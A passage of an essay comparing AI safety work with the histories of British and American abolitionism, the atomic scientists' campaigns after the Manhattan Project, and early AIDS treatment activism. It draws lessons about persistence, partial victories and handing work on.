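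The public was much easier to persuade. Fewer than one man in ten could vote, but in 1788 more than 60,000 people signed petitions to abolish or reform the slave trade. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade and four in favour. Timewise Traveller's *Britain Outlaws the Slave Trade 1807* gives about 400,000 signatures for that year. Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people had given up sugar because slaves grew it.

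Parliament moved more slowly. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in the House of Commons, lost his first bill in 1791 by 163 votes to 88. On 2 April 1792 he moved for immediate abolition, but the home secretary, Henry Dundas, inserted the word "gradually" (Mullen, 2021, *Henry Dundas*). The Commons passed the weakened motion by 230 votes to 85 and later set 1796 as the date for the trade to end, but the House of Lords would not agree. Britain and France went to war in 1793, and the government began to treat every reform movement as a threat.

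Wilberforce tried again to abolish the slave trade in 1796 and lost by 74 votes to 70, while a dozen of his supporters were at the opera, according to Understanding Slavery. In 1804 a bill passed the Commons by 69 to 36 but failed in the Lords. In 1805 the Commons voted abolition down again, the eleventh failure in 15 years according to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*.

In 1806 the campaigners took a less direct route, supporting a government bill to stop British traders from supplying slaves to foreign territories. The bill looked like an ordinary wartime measure. Wilberforce and his allies deliberately paid it little attention, and their opponents noticed its importance too late. Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning* estimates that the measure destroyed between two thirds and three quarters of the British slave trade. Full abolition followed in 1807,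 by 100 votes to 34 in the Lords and 283 to 16 in the Commons. Abolition's share of the votes cast in the Commons had risen from 35% in 1791 to 95%. Anyone who had judged its prospects in 1805 by the number of earlier defeats would have been badly wrong.

### The heirs change the plan

The committee's theory was wrong. Planters who could no longer replace the slaves they worked to death gave them better food and somewhat easier conditions, and by the 1820s the birth rate was rising. Brycchan Carey notes that public interest had waned after 1807. When campaigners founded a new society in 1823 to end slavery itself, Clarkson and Wilberforce became vice-presidents, but younger members, above all Thomas Fowell Buxton, did much of the work.

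Clarkson, now in his sixties, went back on the road and helped start more than 200 local committees. He called on people who had helped him decades before, or more often on their children. He and the other veterans still favoured freeing the slaves gradually. More than 70 women's societies disagreed, and many of their members had read the Quaker pamphleteer Elizabeth Heyrick, who wanted immediate freedom. By the late 1820s the abolitionists were demanding immediate emancipation, according to Gloucestershire County Council's *Thomas Fowell Buxton 1786-1845*. The founders had passed on a mistaken theory and an overcautious plan, and their successors were right to abandon both.

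Enslaved people were meanwhile acting for themselves, and at the end of 1831 more than 20,000 of them rebelled in Jamaica. Mother Jones reports that about 200 died in the fighting and that the authorities executed more than 340 others. The revolt helped convince the British establishment that slavery had become too expensive to keep. In 1833 Parliament passed an Emancipation Act that compensated the owners and made the former slaves keep working for them for a time. Nearly 800,000 people became fully free on 1 August 1838.

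Of the twelve men who had met in the printing shop in 1787, only Clarkson was still alive in 1838. He then worked against American slavery until he died in 1846, as Quakers & Slavery records. The United States abolished slavery 19 years after his death.

### Frederick Douglass in 1857

By the end of 1784, American abolitionists had all but ended slavery in northern New England and had won laws for gradual abolition in Pennsylvania, Rhode Island and Connecticut, according to *The New York Review of Books*. But slavery grew in the South. In January 1831, William Lloyd Garrison started a Boston newspaper, *The Liberator*, to demand an immediate end to slavery. He relied on moral persuasion and thought that electoral politics corrupted everyone who took part. He became the most famous white abolitionist, but his circle was always a minority of the movement.

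The 1850s went badly for all of them. An 1850 law required Northerners to help return people who had escaped slavery, and an 1854 law opened western territories to slavery where Congress had banned it. In March 1857 the Supreme Court ruled against Dred Scott, an enslaved man who had sued for his freedom because his owner had taken him to live in the free state of Illinois. Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress had no power to keep slavery out of the territories.

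Two months later Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery as a young man, spoke about the ruling at an abolitionist meeting in New York, and afterwards expanded his remarks into a pamphlet. He admitted that the government, the churches of the South, the army and the courts were all on the slaveholders' side, and that he could not know when slavery would end. Even so, Douglass, in *The Dred Scott Decision*, declared that "my hopes were never brighter than now." His reasons come to roughly this:

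1. God's law gives every person a right to liberty. No court can repeal it, and God brings good out of evil in history.
2. Every attempt to silence the debate over slavery has made the debate louder, and the Dred Scott ruling will do the same.
3. Antislavery conviction has grown from almost nothing and has never stopped growing.
4. There are only 400,000 slaveholders. The free states have 14 million people, with a free press and the vote.
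5. Enslaved people have already planned revolts, and may rise again with better leadership.
6. The Constitution, read by its plain words, does not authorize slavery, so Americans can abolish it without breaking up their country.

He concluded that slavery was certain to end, "in peace or in blood."

The first reason mattered a great deal to Douglass, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that God intervenes in history. Of the others, the fourth is the strongest, because it identifies people who had the means to end slavery and might come to want to. To support the second, he listed the political settlements since 1820 that were supposed to close the question of slavery. By his count they had lasted 15 years, then ten, five, four and two. This is good evidence that the question would not stay closed, but all those settlements had favoured the slaveholders, so a pessimist could have read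 the list as a series of defeats arriving faster and faster. Douglass also told his audience that the movement had never lost a battle, which was plainly untrue.

Douglass was right about the outcome. The ruling angered many Northern voters, Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860, and slavery ended in 1865 after a civil war. Whether it would have ended without the abolitionists is a separate question. But Douglass's hope had been conditional even in 1857, when he said his people might need to find another country if the free states meekly accepted the ruling. By early 1861 he was preparing to visit Haiti with that possibility in mind, but the outbreak of war kept him at home.

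Unlike Douglass, who was certain of success but did not know when to expect it, many AI safety workers have a rough idea of when the crisis will come but little confidence about how it will end.

### What kept them working

Religion gave the abolitionists both a sense of duty and a belief in providence. Lay believed he had a duty to denounce slave owners whether or not they listened. Douglass said something similar at the start of his speech: "It is not for us to be governed by our hopes or our fears." This kind of duty does not depend on there being a future, and although both men got theirs from their faith, a person can have a strong sense of duty without believing in God. Providence, the belief that God will see justice done, requires both faith and a future in which justice can be done. Because Douglass believed in it, he expected the cause to win even if he did not live to see it. Few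 people who put the chance of human extinction at 50% can have that confidence in their own cause.

The abolitionists also felt solidarity with people who were suffering at that moment. Equiano and Douglass had been slaves. Clarkson came to feel it by seeing the evidence for himself, and he bought shackles and thumbscrews from a Liverpool shop to show to newspaper editors. In Sheffield, 769 metalworkers, whose knives and scissors slave traders used as currency, petitioned against the trade in 1789 and said they considered the case of the African nations as their own. This solidarity didn't depend on faith or on a long future. Helping one person escape was worth doing even if slavery lasted for ever. An existential catastrophe has no victims yet to rescue or interview, but it would kill everyone the AI safety worker loves, and some people find that motivating enough.

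Enslaved people's resistance encouraged those who campaigned on their behalf. Douglass told his audience about a man who knew of a planned revolt and took 750 lashes rather than reveal it. In Jamaica a woman set fire to a sugar works and shouted, before the militia shot her, "I know I shall die for it, but my children shall be free!" She knew she would not live to see the result, and she had more right than anyone in London to say it was worth it. Resistance also put pressure on the authorities that petitions could not. AI safety workers have no close equivalent to this resistance. Much of the public dislikes AI, but mostly for reasons different from theirs.

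Partial victories took time, but much less than complete success. Lay had the decision of 1758, and the campaigners in Parliament had the law of 1806. Even an empty victory could be useful. African Business' *Slavery* (2011) reprints a Commons speech in which an MP reminded the House that it had condemned the trade more than 14 years earlier and had done nothing since. He thought the House's reputation now obliged it to act. But partial victories can also do harm. The word "gradually" let politicians call themselves abolitionists while the ships kept sailing for another 15 years. *Have we already lost?* had counted on AI companies' voluntary promises to halt dangerous development. Those promises may prove to be a victory of the same kind.

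The belief that others will continue the work takes the longest to confirm. Clarkson could see evidence for it when an old supporter's son or daughter answered the door.

### Would they have been abolitionists?

AI safety and effective altruist writers have used abolition both to encourage and to accuse one another. The historian Rutger Bregman, who is not an AI safety worker, used it as encouragement in the BBC's 2025 Reith Lectures, the last of which was largely about AI. *Rutger Bregman on Fighting For Humanity In the Age of the Machine*, from Stanford's Corporations and Society Initiative, reports that he held up the abolition movement as a model because religious believers and secular followers of the Enlightenment had fought slavery together. He told his audience that humanity's survival was not guaranteed, but that there was beauty in trying anyway.

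Another historian, Goldman (2025), credited Bregman for an earlier lecture on British antislavery in *Moral and Historical Confusion at the BBC*, but complained that he used history as raw material for a message. Anyone who looks to the past for encouragement can face that charge. In Bregman's case, the abolitionists support the point about alliances better than the point about beauty. Clarkson wanted to end the slave trade, and would surely have been appalled to hear that a fine attempt was enough.

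Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, made the accusation in *EAs would mostly not have been abolitionists* (2025), which imagines a conversation on the EA Forum in 1858. An effective altruist whose uncle owns slaves complains that the abolitionists are extreme and purist, and asks how he is supposed to get the job he trained for, running a plantation. Elmore was criticizing effective altruists who work for AI companies or stay friendly with them. Readers voted the post down to a score of minus 23.

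Jesse Gainsburg, whose reply was much more popular than the post, objected that slavery had caused actual suffering, while reasonable people disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Eric Neyman thought that an abolitionist was simply someone who opposed slavery, and that the vast majority of effective altruists would have opposed it. Ben West pointed to the New York Manumission Society, which promoted gradual emancipation although more than half of its members owned slaves. Elmore answered that freeing individual slaves was not the same as abolishing slavery, and that West's example sounded like the AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. West conceded that Elmore's imaginary effective altruist was not a radical abolitionist.

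Elmore and Neyman were partly arguing about a word. Neyman is probably right in his sense of it, but that sense is easy to satisfy. The historian Christopher Brown, in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, says that anyone who reflected on slavery could see both that it was wrong and that it was how the world worked. Antislavery feeling was widespread in Britain by the 1780s, but few people acted on it. Lay and Clarkson were unusual because they reorganized their lives around an opinion that many of their contemporaries vaguely shared. Elmore was asking how many effective altruists would have done that, and nobody knows. But she was too hard on gradualists. The slave-owning gentlemen of the Manumission Society had lobbied for the gradual abolition law that New York passed in 1799.

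Some effective altruists worry that their methods would have steered them away from abolition. They look for problems on which extra effort will achieve a lot, and in 1738 slavery did not look like one. A careful analyst might have advised Lay to give up on abolition and pay for better conditions on the plantations. This is a fair warning against dismissing a cause because its odds are low, but we remember Lay because others eventually won. An analyst who had funded every lone campaigner of the 1730s would have wasted most of the money.

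Gainsburg's objection also affects what AI safety workers can take from the comparison. Lay could be certain that slavery was happening and that it was wrong, and doubted only whether it would end, while AI safety workers are also unsure about the danger itself. Crude comparisons with slavery may also alienate people whose ancestors suffered it, according to Sentience Institute, which studies social movements for lessons about animal advocacy.

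Douglass left a more useful comparison for people who work at AI companies. Garrison wanted the free states to leave the Union so that they would no longer share responsibility for slavery. Douglass answered that if he had helped pirates capture a ship full of people, he could not clear his conscience by jumping into a boat and declaring no union with pirates. He would stay aboard, commit no more piracy, and use his position to save the captives. Some safety researchers give much the same reason for staying at companies they distrust. But Douglass's argument requires giving up piracy, and a researcher whose work also makes the company's AI more powerful may not have met that condition.

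### Who inherits

Inherited work depends mainly on somebody taking it over while it can still make a difference. The whole process may take a century, but each handover can be quick. Lay knew Sandiford for less than a year, and Clarkson picked up Benezet's book within about a year of Benezet's death. AI safety has plenty of potential successors. New people join the field every year and much of its research is public, so a stranger may finish a project within a few months of a researcher abandoning it.

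It is much less certain that the successors of today's AI safety workers will have enough time. The abolitionists could lose eleven times in 15 years and keep trying because Parliament would meet again the next year. Their defeats were terrible for the people who remained enslaved, but the cause and its supporters survived. An existential catastrophe would kill the successors along with everyone else, so no one would be left to read what earlier workers wrote.

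An AI safety worker who puts the chance of such a catastrophe this century at 25%, the median among the 59 leaders surveyed in February 2026, can still put the chance that someone will be there to inherit the work at 75%. Someone who thinks the catastrophe will almost certainly happen within ten years can count only on colleagues and perhaps a few cohorts of students to continue it. That person would do well to hand the work over early, by publishing half-finished results and training replacements now, because Benezet's method of leaving good books for a stranger to find may take too long.

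## Atomic scientists and carrying on after the main aim is lost

The scientists who built the atomic bomb were also short of time. In June 1945 a group of them in Chicago thought other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American head start. Of all the historical cases, theirs is the closest to AI safety, because they were experts warning about a technology they had helped to make. They tried to prevent the bombing of Japan and a nuclear arms race, and they failed at both. Many of them carried on with a smaller aim that still mattered.

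### Leo Szilard and the Franck Report

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian Jewish physicist, changed his aims several times. *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* (Mian, 2015) describes how Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and saw that it could produce bombs. He first tried to keep the physics secret. When other physicists published anyway in 1939, he tried to stop Germany from getting the bomb first. He and Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt, and Szilard later joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the weapon.

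By early 1945 Germany was nearly beaten, and Szilard wanted to prevent a postwar arms race. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard, but the president died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk, according to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002). Szilard instead saw James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage. Szilard said afterwards that the world would be better off if he had become the American secretary of state and Byrnes a physicist in Hungary.

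Szilard then joined a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory under James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had worked on poison gas for Germany in the First World War. The chemist Eugene Rabinowitch drafted its report, dated 11 June. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, reasoned as follows:

1. Other countries know the basic physics and can find uranium, so secrecy will protect the United States for a few years at most.
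2. A larger arsenal will not protect it either, because a rival that fears being outgunned will be tempted to strike first.
3. Real protection therefore requires an international agreement, with controls on uranium or on what becomes of it.
4. Such an agreement depends on trust, which a surprise attack on Japan would damage.
5. If no agreement is possible, an early attack is still a mistake, because it starts the arms race before the United States has built up a large lead.

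The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. The fifth step is the shrewdest, since it gave even people who despaired of an agreement a reason to wait. But the committee wrote much less about how to end the war with Japan, which was what officials most wanted to know.

Arthur Compton, who directed the laboratory, forwarded the report with a memo that Byers thinks he wrote to blunt its effect. Four days later, Compton and three other senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. In *Not just Oppenheimer*, von Hippel (2024) objects that officials had asked the physicists only about Japan's reaction, not about what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack. The committee's forecast was good, since the first Soviet test came in August 1949,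 four years after Hiroshima.

### Going on record in secret

Szilard next tried a petition to President Harry Truman. Szilard (1945), in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, told colleagues that it rested on purely moral considerations. He thought it important for many scientists to go "clearly and unmistakably on record" against using the bomb, however small the petition's chance of influencing events. He noted that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though protest would have been dangerous and perhaps useless. The scientists risked little more than their superiors' displeasure, so they had less excuse for silence. Larisa Bogoraz gave a similar reason at the Red Square trial when she said that silence would have meant lying.

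Szilard and 69 others signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), on 17 July. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, the military head of the project. Groves, who had long disliked Szilard, did not send the petition on until August, and an assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret, according to the Nuclear Museum. Truman never saw it. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

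Byers doubts that Franck's group believed they could change the decision. If she is right, they acted much as Gorbanevskaya did in 1968. But foreign newspapers published Gorbanevskaya's letter within four days of her protest, while the stamp on Szilard's cover letter shows that officials did not declassify it until 1961. Going on record gave the signatories at least a clearer conscience, but for years hardly anyone could read what they had signed.

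Rabinowitch later decided that they should have broken the rules, and he regretted having tried only the official channels. In 1971, after Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, Rabinowitch wrote to *The New York Times* that he had spent sleepless nights before Hiroshima wondering whether to tell the American people, through a newspaper, what their government was about to do. He now felt that he would have been right to do it. He might well have gone to prison without saving anyone, since polls taken just after Hiroshima found that more than 80% of Americans approved of the bombing.

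### One victory and one defeat

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public, and for about a year almost everyone wanted to hear them because of the bombing they had tried to prevent. In early 1944 Szilard had already feared that people would not take the danger seriously enough to keep the peace unless they had seen the bomb used (The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians*).

In the autumn of 1945, groups from the project's laboratories founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, notes that most of its members were young and that the best-connected laboratory leaders stayed out. In Chicago, Rabinowitch helped start the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose cover from 1947 showed a clock set a few minutes before midnight. He edited it for most of the rest of his life.

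The younger scientists first fought a bill drafted by the War Department because they feared it would put even university research in nuclear physics under military secrecy. Oppenheimer and two other famous physicists urged Congress to pass it quickly. The younger scientists opened a small Washington office staffed by volunteers and lobbied against the bill, which had stalled by the end of 1945. In August 1946 Truman signed a different law, which gave control of atomic energy to a civilian commission.

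Civilian control of atomic energy was a victory, but it did more for science than for peace. Congress had tightened the new law as fear of spies grew, and the civilian commission went on to make tens of thousands of warheads.

The scientists cared more about international control, which they failed to get. In 1946 a US government report that Oppenheimer helped write proposed that an international authority take charge of dangerous nuclear materials everywhere. The United States took an altered version to the United Nations but would not give up its bombs until controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused to give up the right to build its own while the Americans had them. In May 1948 The Spectator's *No Control of Atomic Energy* reported that the attempt had failed with "hardly a flicker of public interest."

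Some of the scientists were deeply distressed. After the first Soviet test, Time quoted the chemist Harold Urey as saying, "We were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right." James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron and worked on the British bomb project, began taking sleeping pills in 1941, when he realized the weapon was possible. He told an interviewer 28 years later that he didn't think he had missed a night since.

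The movement was also running out of money and allies. Investigators treated scientists who favoured agreements with the Soviet Union as possible spies, and some lost the security clearances they needed for their work. Drueding found that the organizations had set out to combine scientific facts with political opinions but began telling their members to separate them. By 1950 the movement had mostly shut down. In 1949 an advisory committee under Oppenheimer had urged the government not to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered its development.

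### What was still worth doing

Even if nobody can stop an arms race, people may still be able to make it less dangerous. In the 1950s, campaigners began working to protect children from radioactive fallout from tests and to get scientists on opposite sides to talk to each other.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. In 1944 American intelligence concluded that Germany had no serious bomb program. Rotblat also recalled hearing Groves say at dinner that the project's new purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. He was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds, and his resignation did not slow work on the bomb. He went into medical physics in Britain.

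Ten years later Rotblat helped the philosopher Bertrand Russell find signatories for a statement about the hydrogen bomb. Einstein endorsed it shortly before his death in 1955. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto reported that the people who knew most about the new weapons were the gloomiest, and called on scientists from all countries to meet. They met in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and Rotblat became the first secretary general of the conferences named after the village.

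The Pugwash meetings were private and often technical. Their working groups worked on proposals for agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so that these were ready when governments wanted them. A vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences credited such informal talks with helping to bring about the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash in 1995, when he was 87. He had never given up on abolishing nuclear weapons, and worked on smaller agreements in the meantime.

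The campaign against testing had a more immediate purpose, which was to stop radioactive fallout. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated an inhabited atoll and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Volunteers in St. Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth, and scientists found radioactive strontium in them. The chemist Linus Pauling collected 11,000 scientists' signatures against atmospheric testing, and a Senate subcommittee summoned him to ask whether Communists were helping him. In 1961 Andrei Sakharov, not yet a dissident, told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that most of a planned series of tests was unnecessary. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

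Two years later, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought them close to war, Khrushchev and President John F. Kennedy agreed to a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it, so the arms race hardly paused, but people everywhere absorbed much less fallout. Reducing fallout is a good example of a replacement aim, because it would have been worth achieving even if every larger aim had failed.

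The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty also hurt the movement. *From Activism to Apathy*, a history by Boyer, dates the public's loss of interest in nuclear weapons from that year. Tests were easier to forget once they moved underground. The *Bulletin* moved its clock back to 12 minutes before midnight, which Time's *Turning Back the Clock* called a "strange triumph" for a magazine whose clock was meant to scare people. A partial victory can remove the grievance that brought in most of a cause's supporters.

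Governments still made further agreements. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and those that already had them promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Kennedy had feared that 15 or more countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it now, so the treaty has worked fairly well, though the nuclear states have largely not kept their promise on disarmament.

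Szilard kept inventing projects until he died in 1964. In 1962 he founded the Council for a Livable World, which still lobbies for arms control, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Living Legacy of Council Founder Leo Szilard* (2015). The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* reports that he believed people do not have to succeed to persevere, and that even a narrow margin of hope was enough to act on. This is close to the view behind "Death with Dignity."

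### The freeze and after

The largest campaign came in the early 1980s. The Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union thought it could fight and win a nuclear war, and that the United States had to prepare to do the same. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control*, a 2021 account of the physicist Frank von Hippel's work, describes the Nuclear Weapons Freeze movement as the public's reaction. The movement asked both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, a demand simple enough to put on a ballot. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982.

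Some former insiders joined in, including George Kistiakowsky, a Manhattan Project veteran who had been President Dwight Eisenhower's science adviser. Like Rabinowitch, he had concluded late in life that private advice was not enough. He told his colleagues to forget official channels and help organize a mass movement, writing that "there simply is not enough time left before the world explodes."

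Neither government agreed to a freeze. But in 1986 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, and in 1987 they agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. Mian said in a 2019 lecture that the world's stockpile peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. About 12,000 remain, a fall of more than 80%.

When the Cold War ended, many of the scientists moved on to other problems. Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021), in *Once More Into the Breach*, describe how the members of Congress whom the freeze campaign had educated gave way to others with different concerns. Nuclear policy passed to people with a stake in the weapons, such as those whose states had bases or laboratories. The three physicists started a new coalition in 2020. Its roughly 250 members made about 400 contacts with Congress that autumn, as part of a wider effort to extend the last major US-Russian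 treaty and block money for preparing new tests. Both goals were met, though the coalition was too small to deserve much of the credit.

The extended treaty, New START, expired in February 2026, and no treaty now limits the American and Russian arsenals. The United States had already left the 1972 missile defence treaty in 2002 and the 1987 missile treaty in 2019. In *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, Glaser (2025) told fellow physicists that the number of nuclear weapons was increasing for the first time since the Cold War. Mian warned in his 2019 lecture against assuming that arms control only moves forward. People who settle for a smaller aim will probably have to keep defending it after they achieve it.

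### How much did protest achieve?

Lawrence Wittner argues in his three-volume history, *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, that protest restrained governments that would otherwise have built more weapons and perhaps used them. Much of his evidence comes from officials. In 1956, the American ambassador to the United Nations complained that the atomic bomb's bad name was inhibiting the United States from using it. Kennedy's science adviser gave much of the credit for the test ban to Pauling and two protest groups.

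Sceptics offer other explanations. Leaders avoided nuclear war because they feared retaliation, as deterrence theorists such as Kenneth Waltz argued. They signed treaties when weapons became too expensive, especially for the struggling Soviet economy. Individual leaders' choices also mattered. The freeze campaign had passed its peak before the Soviet leadership chose Gorbachev in 1985, and without him it might have achieved little.

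The evidence does not consistently favour either side. Deterrence explains fairly well why the superpowers did not attack each other, but less well why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, which had none, although its allies did. Public anger about fallout could explain why the test ban stopped the tests that spread most of it but allowed underground ones. But underground tests were also the hardest to detect from abroad, and the two governments could not agree on inspections, so the treaty might have taken the same form without any protest.

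Von Hippel's account of missile defence is the clearest case for the campaigners. In the late 1960s the Defense Department planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of major American cities. Scientists had privately told the government that the system would not work and would provoke a Soviet build-up, but President Lyndon Johnson went ahead. Then suburban residents, fearing a nuclear accident nearby, began to protest. Two senior government advisers published the technical case against the system in *Scientific American*. The scientists' arguments had barely changed, but politicians were afraid of the residents who were now listening to them, and members of Congress suddenly wanted to understand the arguments. Support fell, and the government eventually negotiated most of the system away in the 1972 treaty.

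Gorbachev's foreign minister said that the phrase "new thinking," the name for their foreign policy, came from the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. He may have claimed that origin because it was flattering, but the Pugwash meetings had been presenting such ideas to Soviet scientists for nearly 30 years. The campaigners probably mattered most in combination with other causes. They made some choices easier and others more embarrassing, and had policies ready when a leader wanted them.

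### Two lessons drawn for AI

AI safety workers have studied this history closely, beginning with Szilard. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, asked the researcher Katja Grace to check the story that he had foreseen a dangerous technology years ahead and successfully reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes her conclusions. Szilard's predictions were impressively accurate. His actions had mixed results:

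- He secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934. It is unclear whether he wanted to hide the idea or to alert the military, but the patent did neither.
- He persuaded many physicists to withhold their results, until the Frenchman Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published. Several governments then started weapons programs.
- He probably slowed the German project on average, but it was so far behind for other reasons that this may not have mattered.
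- His and Einstein's warning led Roosevelt to set up a committee, which does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American program.

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis drew a harsher lesson from how Szilard and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to influence decisions about the bomb between 1944 and 1946. Bohr met both Roosevelt and Winston Churchill in 1944 and urged them to approach the Soviet Union before an arms race began. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic, but Churchill was so angry that he wanted Bohr confined. Soon afterwards the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and have Bohr watched. Burja and Lerangis conclude that only people with the power to decide can reliably affect what happens, and that expertise, prestige, access and good arguments are not enough.

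The two studies mostly agree. Grace shows that a person can be right years in advance and still change little, and Burja and Lerangis offer a reason. Szilard might have agreed with them. For years he planned a society called the Bund, which would select gifted teenagers and train them as "a spiritual leadership class", but the plan came to nothing (Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021)).

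The claim is a sound warning to experts who think a good memo will be enough, but it goes too far as a general rule, and one set of failures could not establish it anyway. The physicists with the most access supported the War Department's bill, and young physicists with almost none defeated it. Pauling had no power to decide anything, and he picketed the White House the day before he went there for dinner. He and the young physicists influenced decisions by persuading voters and members of Congress, whom the decision-makers could not ignore.

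Another danger of seeking power is that governments and companies tend to give influence to people who share their goals. Compton and Oppenheimer sat on the panel that advised on using the bomb, and they endorsed what officials already intended. Compton, at least, seems to have believed in the plan. Similarly, a safety researcher who rises at an AI company may have been promoted for causing little trouble.

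The history after 1946 may be more useful than the earlier period to someone who thinks the best outcome for AI is already out of reach. Some methods from those years are already in use. Since 2023, for instance, Chinese and Western AI researchers have met in a series of dialogues that resemble the Pugwash conferences. But a smaller aim helps only if outcomes between complete success and catastrophe are worth achieving. Ending atmospheric nuclear tests spared people from fallout, whatever happened to the arsenals. Measures against AI-assisted crime or accidents can likewise prevent harm even if the larger aim fails. If the main danger is a single irreversible loss of control, however, achieving a smaller aim has to make that loss less likely or at least delay it.

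### Success or luck

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. That would have relieved the scientists of 1945 and surprised many of them. Luck was part of the reason. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a computer warning of five incoming American missiles and correctly guessed that it was false, but another officer might have guessed differently.

The absence of a nuclear war in the 77 years since the first Soviet test is weak evidence about how high the risk has been. If the risk was 1% each year, and the years were independent, the chance of getting through all of them without a war was 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%. If the yearly risk was only 0.1%, the chance was about 93%. A yearly risk ten times lower therefore only doubles the chance of avoiding war over the whole period.

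The same arithmetic applies to the campaigners. If they halved a yearly 1% risk of war for 40 years, they raised the chance of avoiding war over that period from about 67% to 82%, which would be an enormous achievement. Yet in 67 cases out of 100 there would have been no war anyway, in 18 there would have been a war despite the campaigners, and only in the remaining 15 would they have prevented one. People in the 67 cases and people in the 15 would all have seen 40 years of peace, so they could not tell from that alone whether the campaigners had prevented a war.

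The lack of a catastrophe so far can be a success, but it doesn't prove that the campaigners prevented one. Their best evidence comes from particular episodes, such as the vanished interceptors and the end of atmospheric tests, where their actions can be traced to a decision. AI safety workers who live to see advanced AI turn out well will probably be no better able to tell whether they prevented a disaster or were lucky.

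## AIDS treatment activists and working against a personal deadline

Nuclear campaigners were trying to prevent a disaster that has not happened, whereas AIDS activists were living through one that many of them expected to kill them within a few years. This gave their work a personal deadline, and winning the political argument would not be enough to meet it, because someone also had to find a drug that worked.

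AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that slowly destroys the immune system's CD4 cells until ordinary germs become dangerous. American doctors first described it in 1981, mostly in gay men. In *AIDS Activism and the Politics of Emotion*, Kinsman interviews Deborah Gould, a sociologist and former activist, who says that almost 20,000 people had died by late 1986 and that President Reagan had not yet given a policy speech on the subject. In March 1987, activists in New York founded the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), which used street protest and civil disobedience to demand treatment. At the movement's height, the United States had more than 80 such groups. Also in March 1987, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, approved AZT, the first drug against HIV.

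### How patients became experts

John James, a former computer programmer who edited a newsletter on AIDS treatments, told his readers in 1986 that relying only on official institutions for information was "a form of group suicide." Companies, officials and doctors had their own interests, and he wanted patients to take part in decisions alongside them.

In October 1988 more than 1,000 people protested at the FDA's headquarters. Demonstrations made officials listen, but slogans were a poor way to criticize the design of a particular trial, so ACT UP's New York group set up a Treatment and Data Committee. Some of its members later founded the Treatment Action Group (TAG). The sociologist Steven Epstein, who later wrote *Impure Science*, a history of this activism, described in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) how activists taught themselves the science. In his account, Mark Harrington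 was writing film scripts when he joined ACT UP. He stayed up one night listing all the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. One virologist thought Harrington's first talk to AIDS researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he later called Harrington an important contributor. In San Francisco, Brenda Lein took home a stack of papers on one drug, about a foot high, and read it about ten times before it made sense.

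Researchers listened to the activists because of what they knew, and also because trials needed patients' cooperation. A trial fails if too few patients join or if those who join ignore its rules, and the activists could plausibly claim to know what patients would accept. Researchers preferred people who had taken no other drugs, because their results were easier to interpret. Terry Sutton, who was at risk of going blind from an infection, could not join a trial of a drug he hoped would save his sight because he had already tried another. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible. Other patients lied to get into trials or secretly took extra medicines, so rules meant to keep the data clean were making the data less reliable. Activists argued that trials open to ordinary patients would be both fairer and more informative. Some statisticians already agreed, and trials began to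 admit a wider range of people and let them take other medicines.

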